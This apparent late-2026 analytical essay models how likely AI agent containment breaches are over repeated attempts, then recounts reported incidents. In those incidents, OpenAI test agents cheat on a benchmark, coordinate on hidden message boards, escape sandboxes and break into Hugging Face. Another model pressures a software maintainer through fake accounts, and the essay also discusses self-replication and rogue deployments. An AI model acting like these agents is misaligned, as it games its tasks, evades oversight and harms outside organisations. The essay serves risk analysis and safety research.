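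Let *h* = *s* + *g* + *e* be the chance that the run ends at any given attempt. To commit a breach at attempt *t*, the agent must first get through *t* − 1 attempts without any ending, which has probability (1 − *h*)^(*t*−1), and then commit the breach, which has probability *e*. Adding this up over a budget of *K* attempts gives

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

As the budget grows, the bracket approaches 1 and *F*(*K*) approaches *e*/*h*. This limit is the share of all endings that are breaches, and it can be far below 1. Suppose that at each attempt an agent has a 10% chance of finishing, a 5% chance of stopping safely and a 0.1% chance of a breach. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of a breach on that task is only about 0.7%. The risk stays at 0.1% for each attempt the agent makes, but the agent will almost certainly finish or stop safely before a breach occurs.

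The long-run probability of a breach alone doesn't show how likely one is within a realistic number of attempts. Bouke compares two agents that keep trying until they finish, commit a breach or run out of attempts. One has a 1% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of a breach at each attempt, and the other has a 10% chance of each. With unlimited attempts, both would commit a breach half the time. Within ten attempts, the slower agent has about a 9% chance of a breach and the faster one about 45%. Operators can also use the model to cap the number of attempts. If the operator of the slower agent will accept at most a 5% chance of a breach, it can allow up to five attempts.

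When an agent cannot complete a task within its limits, *s* is zero and the long-run chance of a breach becomes *e*/(*e* + *g*). In the earlier example, this raises the agent's chance of ever committing a breach from 0.7% to about 2%. If the agent also never gives up and nothing else can stop it, a breach becomes certain given enough attempts, even though the chance at each attempt is still only one in a thousand. A breach is therefore "only a matter of time" when an agent has an impossible task, no way to give up, no monitor that can shut it down and no limit on retries. An operator can remove most of these conditions fairly easily.

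Some evidence suggests that models misbehave less when they have a way to give up. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, contains tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. Bouke reports that letting OpenAI's GPT-5 flag a task for a person cut its cheating rate on one group of tasks from 54% to 9%. Cheating on a test is less serious than breaking out of a sandbox, and the published totals don't show whether the model stopped more often or behaved differently in some other way once it had the option.

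Bouke also expresses the chance of a breach as *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and *b*, the boundary yield, is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke re-analyses, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the boundary failed in about half of the runs that tested it. In another evaluation, 23 of 25 runs included a prohibited attempt, but only three of those succeeded. Attempt rates were similar in the two cases, so the difference in breach rates apparently came mostly from better barriers.

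Halving either *a* or *b* halves *e*. Developers mostly influence *a*, through training, and whoever runs the environment mostly controls *b*, so each can lower *e*. The two factors aren't fully separate, since an agent that is blocked may give up or look for another way out.

The simple formula also assumes that the chance of a breach stays the same from one attempt to the next. It may change, particularly if the agent knows how many attempts it has left. Experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that the chance of success at each step depends on the length of the task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two openly available models the same exercise at two lengths. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps shared by both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. If breach rates behave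 similarly, a rate that testers measure with a budget of 20 attempts can't safely be applied to a budget of 2,000.

### A thousand copies

A popular model runs as many copies at once, which multiplies the number of attempts without any time passing. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of escaping during some period, and the copies are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

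A single copy would need a thousand such periods to reach the same figure. Likewise, the agent with a 0.7% chance of a breach per task has about an even chance of at least one breach over a hundred tasks.

Because of this, a company can produce a rising hazard just by finding more customers. Suppose its copies start with a combined hazard of 0.1% a month and the company doubles their number every six months. The combined hazard is then the rising one in the table, with a median time to first escape of 38 months, although the model and its safeguards have not changed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a way to predict this effect of scale by estimating how likely each test query is to produce a bad response and extrapolating to larger numbers of queries. This works only if the test queries resemble those that users will send later.

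Independence is a strong assumption for copies that share the same weights. Bouke notes that without it, the chance of at least one escape could lie anywhere between the chance for a single copy and the sum of the chances for all of them, which for these 1,000 copies means between 0.1% and 100%. At the low end, all the copies share one flaw and react to it together, so escapes are rare but involve all 1,000 copies at once. The expected number of escaped copies is one in every case. Compared with copies that fail together, independent copies are more likely to produce at least one escape but less likely to produce a mass escape.

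A thousand copies that share what they learn and make ten attempts each might behave like one agent making 10,000 attempts, but Bouke treats this only as a starting hypothesis. Sharing could help the copies find a way out sooner, or it could help them finish the task sooner, leaving them no reason to look for one.

### What a record without escapes proves

If a system has run for a long time without escaping, its hazard is probably not very high. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high it could still be. If an event has a chance *p* per trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without an event, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

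*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests in which researchers try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives none in 520 prompts could still give them up to 0.57% of the time, and the limit falls to 0.14% if it gives none in 2,100. A model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand would have a 59% chance of giving none in 520. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a proposed benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, uses the rule to set its sample size. To show that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs, testers need a few hundred runs with no damage.

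If the rule is applied to months, two years without an escape are consistent with a hazard of up to about 12% a month, which would mean a 78% chance of an escape in the following year. They are also consistent with a hazard of zero. Running more copies doesn't lower the upper limit on next year's overall risk, because a thousand copies provide a thousand times as much evidence about each copy but also a thousand times as many opportunities for an escape. That limit depends on how past exposure compares with future exposure, and while a product's use is growing fast, most of its exposure is still to come.

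The trials also have to be independent, and usually they aren't, because test writers often produce many variations on a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation between them, the effective number of trials is only about 29% of the actual number. Developers also sometimes leave out the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without a number of trials or a rounding rule, a reported rate of 0% doesn't even establish that the event never happened in the trials.

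For a task with several steps, what can be concluded from a record of no successes also depends on whether a failed attempt loses the progress already made. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues re-analyse a 2024 test of whether two of Google's Gemini models could complete a task relevant to spreading on their own. Each model failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. If a failure sends the model back to the beginning, these forty failures show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the model keeps its progress, they support that 1% limit for only ten attempts.

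A long record can also make systems appear to be getting safer when none of them is. Suppose that half the systems in a large group have a hazard of 10% a month and half have a hazard of 0.1%. At first the average is about 5%. Among those still contained, it is 2.4% after one year and 0.9% after two, because most of the dangerous systems have already escaped and dropped out of the average. Zhao proves a general version of this for AI agents' failures on tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. Other researchers had read the falling rate as a sign that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

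None of this evidence carries over automatically to a stronger model. The old model may have stayed inside because it couldn't find a way out, and its successor may find one on the first day. In Bouke's model, both *a* and *b* can change, since the successor may be more or less inclined to overstep and may choose attempts that the old barriers can't stop. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that logs from an existing agent can be used to judge a changed one only if everything else stays the same and the agent doesn't alter its behaviour in anticipation of the change. Even then, where the new agent acts differently from the old one, the logs may not show what would have happened next.

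Tests have a similar weakness as evidence about deployment. Kaur gives an extreme example of a model that could pass every test because it is harmless on almost everything in the test, yet is harmful on almost everything users ask. A clean result can show that the danger in real use is low only if the test resembles real use, which is harder to arrange when the model can tell that people are testing it.

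### What evaluations leave out

Bouke also audited 102 evaluations of AI agents published between January 2025 and September 2026, along with 22 incident reports, to see whether published research contains the data needed to estimate these hazards. None of the evaluations recorded everything the model requires.

Of the 102, 87 recorded whether the agent overstepped its limits or broke the rules of its task. Only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome, and only 20 recorded both separately. In 79, an agent that ran out of attempts counted as a failure, which hides the difference between an agent that would have stopped safely on the next attempt and one that would have broken out.

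Only 23 of the evaluations distinguished attempts that the environment blocked from attempts that succeeded, and 12 of those did so only partly. Without that distinction, nobody can tell whether a low breach rate reflects a well-behaved agent or a strong barrier. The evaluations also counted attempts in 17 units, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget. The evaluation that came closest to meeting all the requirements released 840 complete runs and recorded blocked attempts, but did not record whether the agents stopped safely.

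The audit has weaknesses. Bouke designed the questions around the model, so evaluations built for other purposes were bound to look incomplete. A second reader who checked a sample of 30 agreed with the first only moderately on several questions, partly because the evaluations were vague. But the main result doesn't depend on how the unclear answers were resolved. Even when Bouke resolved them all in the evaluations' favour, none of the evaluations that released step-by-step records met all the conditions.

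Nobody can yet use published data to work out *e*, *g* and *b* for a deployed agent, or how quickly they change as models improve. Any figure for the months left before such an agent escapes therefore depends on assumed hazard rates. Developers may hold better data privately.

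## What do the breaches of 2026 show about timing?

Evaluations rarely record enough to estimate how quickly an agent's chance of a breach builds up, but real breaches can be dated. Between May and October 2026, developers and outside researchers disclosed dozens of them, mostly from training and testing. The largest began in OpenAI's test systems and ended inside Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

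### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes with no internet access, but the network restrictions were incomplete. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but with fewer safeguards than the customer version has. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, and the times are in UTC.

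- 8 May: In a training run, an agent whose task depended on files it could not reach tried to get onto the internet and failed.
- 12 May: Another agent left a note in shared storage, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the storage into a message board.
- 26 May: Agents reached the internet. At around this time, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.
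- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- 4 to 7 July: The agents' traffic brought down the internal service they were using. Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.
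- 8 July: Agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight. Later that day they started a new message board.
- 9 July: At 02:28, agents took the earliest action that Hugging Face's investigators later managed to recover.
- 11 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cut off their access. The last recovered action dates from 14:14.
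- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- 19 July: At 12:03, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37.
- 20 and 21 July: OpenAI found evidence that its agents were behind the intrusion, told Hugging Face, and went public the next day.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run entirely by AI agents, but Hugging Face could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The technical report followed on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw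 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights OpenAI's admission in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that week. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of it, and they warn that they probably missed some of its errors.

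Hugging Face's own reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. Their pace varied greatly. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* fall from 3,779 on 9 July to 1,135 the next day, then jump to 7,677 on the day of the break-in. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its account of the campaign's length. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half of them.

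In that time they ran commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

### What set the pace

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents quickly worked out the answers by a forbidden method, but believed that an automated grader would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any score.

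This ties the danger to particular tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one of the 700 others. If agents discussed *D* tasks in all, they discussed 0.93*D* of the 198 and 0.07*D* of the 700, and (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) is about 47 whatever *D* was. The ratio compares tasks rather than attempts, so it isn't a hazard ratio, but it is large enough to suggest that the choice of tasks mattered a great deal.

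Reasoning effort, the setting that determines how much a model thinks before it answers, also mattered. OpenAI charted how often agents joined the message board at seven levels of effort. Bouke reads the chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest levels, rising to about 7% at the highest. Few published figures come closer to showing how the risk of misconduct grows with exposure. Exposure here means the amount of thinking rather than elapsed time, so an operator could reduce it by giving agents smaller thinking budgets.

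The time agents needed to reach the internet also fell abruptly. Eighteen days passed between the failed attempt of 8 May and the first success, but after the rebuild in July it took hours. The earliest agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and OpenAI recorded the first contact with an outside website roughly three hours later.

The rebuild had erased the agents' shared notes, which should have slowed them down unless they had kept progress elsewhere. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the old message board and the old route to the internet were open, and it later found that the training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings and communicating through improvised channels. To set an agent back to the start, an operator would have to undo what the model learned in training as well as delete the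 files the agent left behind.

The attack's length, four and a half days, depended on when its coordinators stopped running and when Hugging Face noticed it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, since none had discussed running out of budget. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

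On 19 July, the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But that estimate covers only detection, and testing had continued after OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble in May and June.

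### The other dated breaches

An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website for health insurance statistics on 18 June. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, according to Bouke, and the public learned of it on 24 September. OpenAI therefore took 54 days to notice the agent's activity, and did so three weeks after it began investigating the Hugging Face attack. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

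Outsiders exposed another case. In May, during training, OpenAI's agents began using a dormant German wiki for software developers as a message board. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had known about it for weeks.

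The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began an evaluation on 25 July in which agents had to break into a simulated network. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, but did not clearly tell them which uses were allowed. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI learned of the problem on 3 August and published an account the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The institute counted 19 events outside the limits of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol caused two, neither of which seems to have done any damage, and another developer's models caused the rest. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute's own later account, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts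 to pressure its maintainer. It says that no harm resulted.

Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a group of unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to a Fortune article that month.

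On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model working on a research question in a restricted environment reached the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot, summarising OpenAI's incident report, says that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, writes that this was the first breach OpenAI had reported since it announced tighter security on 18 August. The research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, but OpenAI had not responded when Kahn wrote.

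Times in the table start at the breach, except in the column that shows how long the breach took to happen. The table lists OpenAI's internet breaches of May and July separately because staff rebuilt the system between them.

| Case | Start to breach | Breach to detection | Detection to halt | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, 26 May | 18 days from the first known attempt | Short, but exact time unknown | 40 days, until staff took the service offline | 10 weeks |
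| German wiki, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 3 to 4 months |
| Australian statistics portal, 18 June | Unknown | 54 days | Unknown | 98 days |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet again and attack Hugging Face, from 8 July | About 3 hours | 11.5 days (by OpenAI) | 5.5 hours to the first stops | 8 days (by Hugging Face), 13 days (by OpenAI) |
| False police tip, July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 10 to 14 weeks |
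| UK institute's test, from 25 July | Unknown, at most 3 days | Unknown, at most 3 days | About 1 hour | 7 to 10 days |
| OpenAI model contacts a chatbot, 20 September | Unknown | Within 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours | 5 days |

The time from start to breach matters most to the question of a countdown, but that column of the table has the fewest entries. Only OpenAI's breaches of May and July have a usable figure, and the two differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A third figure comes from a limited internal trial at OpenAI. IT Brief UK reports that earlier systems tended to stop when they ran into a sandbox's limits, whereas the new model kept probing and got through in about an hour. Three hours and one hour are both short, but they come from runs that ended in a breach. The table has no entries for runs that went on for days without one.

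Detection times range from minutes to almost two months. The most recent breach was detected fastest, which might mean that monitoring has improved, or that September breaches that take longer to detect had not yet been found.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On 11 July, the agents' recovered actions averaged about 320 an hour. At that pace, they could take about three more actions in 35 seconds, 800 in the two and a half hours of 20 September, and nearly 1,800 in the five and a half hours of 19 July.

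But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and on 27 June nobody did. Under the plan OpenAI published in August, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. So an hour could pass before anyone gives the order. In Vinge's story of the fast-thinking prisoner, slow keepers delay the escape because the prisoner needs their replies. Agents that already have a way out don't need replies, so slow keepers give them more time to act.

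### Bouke's 22 incidents

Bouke's audit, which also covered the evaluations described earlier, includes 22 incident reports. Four of the incidents happened in 2025 and the rest in 2026. Only one happened in deployment. Twelve happened during evaluations and six during internal tests. In the other three, agents reached public services from a training or evaluation environment.

These breaches fit poorly with a countdown that starts when a company deploys a dangerous system. Of the 22 incidents, 21 happened in training or testing, and the model behind the largest was never meant for customers. The breaches also happened without any agreement that these systems had reached AGI. They support the premise that current agents can, and sometimes will, act in ways that get them past their limits. They also suggest that the risk starts at the first training run with tools, earlier than the release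 date that the usual countdown claim implies.

In 20 of the incidents, the agent had an effect outside its approved limits. The other two were experiments that researchers had designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox. In 19, the agent had open network access, usually from an environment that its operators believed they had isolated. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. Irregular's made-up target happened to share a name with a real website, which one model then attacked. In such breaches, the opening existed from the start, so the delay depended on when an agent happened to try it rather than on anything wearing down over time.

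Agents carried on after reaching their limits in 13 of the incidents. Five reports don't say whether the agent tried to stop. The remaining four are more varied:

- Google's Gemini broke into three real systems during tests by Irregular and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real.
- An Anthropic research model stopped its attack when it realised that the computer it had broken into had nothing to do with its task.
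- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a configuration error prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times.
- In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude 4, the model contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative. Bouke counts this as overstepping its limits, because nobody had authorised it to do so.

The cases of Gemini and the Anthropic research model show that a breach can end without anyone noticing it, but both models stopped only after they had got into someone else's system. The Claude Opus 4.6 case would probably have been the easiest to prevent, since an operator could have fixed the fault in the exit before the run began. In Bouke's terms, the model was inclined to stop but had zero chance of stopping safely.

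The 22 incidents cannot show how often agents stop before overstepping, because an agent that stops leaves nothing to report. They also omit most attempts that a barrier blocked. Bouke notes that the reports don't give the number of failed attempts before each breach or the number of attempts the environment blocked. A reader therefore can't tell whether a breach followed one attempt or ten thousand.

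In the Hugging Face case, if "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, then at most 6% used the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. These percentages are weak evidence about how a single agent would behave alone, because the agents recruited one another. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% soon took part. Once the first agents had found a way in, the chance that another would join depended mostly on whether it had read the messages.

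The breaches cluster between April and July 2026, and their disclosures between July and September. Models were becoming more capable during those months, so a rising hazard could explain some of the clustering. But OpenAI also began searching its old records after the Hugging Face attack, and Kahn counts dozens of further incidents that it acknowledged as a result. Such a search makes breaches appear to increase even if their true rate is constant.

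Slow disclosure distorts the most recent months in the opposite direction. Bouke gives the month of the event and the month of disclosure for 15 of the 2026 incidents. The median gap is three calendar months, and the longest is eight. By that measure, about half of September's breaches would still have been secret in early December. The true median may be longer, because breaches with long delays are the most likely to be missing from the list.

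Totals also depend on what people count. METR had documented 44 incidents when it called for systematic tracking, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Its list includes agents that faked results, which can happen without affecting anything outside a sandbox. Dividing 22 or 44 incidents by the number of months gives a rate of publication, which would be risky to use to predict the next breach.

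### A simulation with assumed inputs

Since nobody has published the probabilities, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, assumed some and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. They based its structure on the Hugging Face case. For an outside organisation to suffer an incident, five things must happen in sequence:

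1. The agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score.
2. It gets past containment.
3. It gains access to something it can use.
4. It keeps that access long enough to act.
5. Nobody detects and blocks it before it affects the outside world.

The chance of an incident in any run is the product of the five probabilities. These depend on the agent's capability, the difficulty of the task, the pressure to score well and the strength of four kinds of control (isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation).

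Ozer and colleagues chose all of these inputs, and the coefficients that convert them into probabilities, without fitting any of them to data from OpenAI or Hugging Face. On a scale from 0 to 1, they drew capability from a distribution averaging about 0.63, and both pressure and difficulty from one averaging 0.57. Weak controls averaged 0.29 and strong ones about 0.8. Ozer and colleagues state that the simulation does not estimate the chance of another such attack.

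Of 100,000 runs with weak controls, 2.5% ended in an incident. Strong isolation alone reduced this to 1.9%, strong monitoring alone to 1.1%, and strong controls of all four kinds to 0.3%. Ozer and colleagues then changed every coefficient at random by up to 25% in either direction and repeated the comparison 300 times. Each time, weak controls produced the most incidents and the full set of strong controls the fewest.

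That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because every version of the model is built on the assumption that stronger controls make an incident less likely. The option with the strongest controls of every kind was therefore almost certain to rank first. The comparison between monitoring and isolation is more informative, but it also depends on the researchers' choice to let monitoring affect both whether anyone detects an agent and how long it keeps its access, while isolation affects only its chance of getting past containment. A laboratory that spent less on isolation because of this result would be relying on that choice.

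The simulation also has no time scale. A run does not represent a day, a task or an attempt, and the model does not specify how many runs take place in a month. If each run stood for one independent evaluation, the chance of at least one incident would pass 50% after 28 evaluations with weak controls and after 230 with the full set. A laboratory that carried out ten evaluations a week would reach that point in about three weeks with weak controls and 23 weeks with the full set. At ten a year, it would take almost three years and 23 years. The full set makes the wait about eight times longer at either pace, but the length of the wait depends on the pace, which the model does not specify, and on probabilities that nobody has measured.

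The five steps leave out two features of the real attack. Each simulated run follows a single chain of events, but hundreds of real agents shared discoveries, so a step that one agent completed could help all the others. The model also assumes that detecting an action prevents an incident if people or programs then refuse permission for it. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring worked, but its staff let the run continue. On 20 September, the monitoring worked again and staff responded within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed.

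## Does getting out of a sandbox mean getting out of control?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept their access for about two and a half days, and OpenAI began stopping its remaining test runs the following week. People ended that breach, though slowly. The countdown claim assumes a worse outcome, in which an AI escapes and stays out. To stay out, it would have to get through several more stages after the breach, and different people could stop it at each one.

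### From a breach to a lasting loss of control

The table lists the stages for a model that escapes by copying itself.

| Stage | What would have to be true | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting outside its limits | The model tries something its operators did not allow, and the barrier gives way | The developer, through training, permissions and sandboxes |
| Copying the weights | It can reach the weight files and move a very large amount of data without anyone blocking the transfer | The developer's security staff |
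| Finding computers | It gets access to servers with enough specialised chips and manages to run there | Cloud companies and other owners of chips |
| Paying for them | It earns a steady income, or keeps using computers it has no right to | Banks, payment companies and the police |
| Staying undetected | Nobody notices the copies, or nobody can trace them | Hosting companies, security researchers and intelligence agencies |
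| Surviving attempts to shut it down | New copies start at least as fast as people remove old ones | Governments and hosting companies, acting across borders |

The order can vary, and some systems could skip stages. An agent that runs on openly available weights doesn't need to steal any. Another kind of agent consists of little more than instructions and memory files, and runs on a company's model through a paid account. It could copy those files far more easily than a model's weights, but the company could stop every copy by closing the accounts. Copies with their own weights are harder to stop because no single company can switch them all off.

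The last stage resembles the spread of a disease. Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average, at random times, and people remove each copy after eight days on average. Each copy then leaves an average of 0.8 successors, and the population dies out. If removal takes 20 days on average, each copy leaves two successors, and the expected number of copies doubles about every two weeks. A population that starts from one copy still has a 50% chance of dying out, because people may remove the early copies before they start many others. With ten independent first copies, that chance falls to about one in a thousand.

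These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. An escape becomes permanent only if copying outpaces removal, and removal works best while there are few copies. Copies of one model may also behave in the same recognizable way, and then a method that finds one would find the rest.

### What researchers have measured

One recent figure for the first stage comes from the UK AI Security Institute's test in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The figure therefore describes one task in permissive conditions, and it does not show whether the model could have copied itself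 anywhere.

Researchers have studied the later stages separately. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called the relevant abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent with these abilities could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems in the real world.

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests such abilities in more detail. The institute worked out what an agent would need to replicate by adapting fault tree analysis, the method Barrett and Baum used for their model of catastrophe. The agent would have to be able to obtain its own weights, get itself running on new computers, obtain money or computing power, and keep its access to those computers for a long time. The published version has 86 tasks in 20 families. Agents attempt them in a sandbox, mostly with simulated versions of outside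 services such as payment companies. In one family, an agent has to set up a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same.

The best model succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest form of nine of them. But the institute counted a success if any of ten attempts worked. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time would pass this test about half the time. A 7% success rate might be enough for an agent that can fail undetected and try again, but it would be low for one whose first failure set off an alarm.

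Results also varied widely between stages. Models were good at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency payments, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the kind of identity check that financial companies use. They also struggled with the more realistic defences around model weights and with setting up copies that would keep running.

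The institute cautions that a model that fails any part probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to put them together. So the test can reassure people about weak models, but it becomes less informative as models improve. Some low scores may also reflect unwillingness, and an agent with a reason to escape might try harder. A few models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks they had not attempted.

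The *RepliBench* abstract concluded that the models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Those models are now old. Around April 2026, TakeOverBench's page of public *RepliBench* results still listed a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and noted that nothing had changed for 13 months. The institute apparently published newer results in December 2025, covering models up to the third quarter of that year, but didn't name the models. It had already predicted that better image generators would soon help models with the identity check. The failures of 2025 therefore don't establish limits on the models of December 2026.

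### Could escaped copies support themselves?

In November 2024, METR examined the stages of finding and paying for computers. In conclusions that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, it found no decisive barrier to escaped agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. METR had at first expected agents to struggle to earn enough, but it calculated that a 5% share of the existing market in one type of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It had also expected them to struggle to get specialised chips without a legal identity, but then identified many ways they might get them.

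The 5% is an assumption, and it would be hard to reach. Escaped agents would be competing with experienced criminals, and each victim who reported a fraud would give police and banks something to trace. The identity checks that every model failed in RepliBench would also hinder agents, at least those without human helpers. METR's conclusion covers whether anything would firmly prevent growth, not how likely growth is or how long it would take. But if the copies did spread widely, removing all of them might require shutting down so many data centres that governments would target only the most harmful copies.

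An escaped model may find it easier to stay undetected than to earn enough money to keep running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes a breach that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 committed in January. Anthropic had a transcript of the run but didn't discover the breach until August. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in July but missed the set that contained this one. It then searched about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. If a copy were running on someone else's servers, Anthropic would have no transcripts to search.

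An AI might also avoid the cost of computers by staying where it is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers "rogue deployments", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. Agents that did this on their developer's machines would need neither stolen weights nor an income. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored those models.

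METR judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not think they could make these highly robust against security and monitoring. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary by a campaign group, attributes this to the agents lacking the strategic judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation. Ordinary technical skill was not the weakness. METR's *June 2026 progress report* notes that current agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks.

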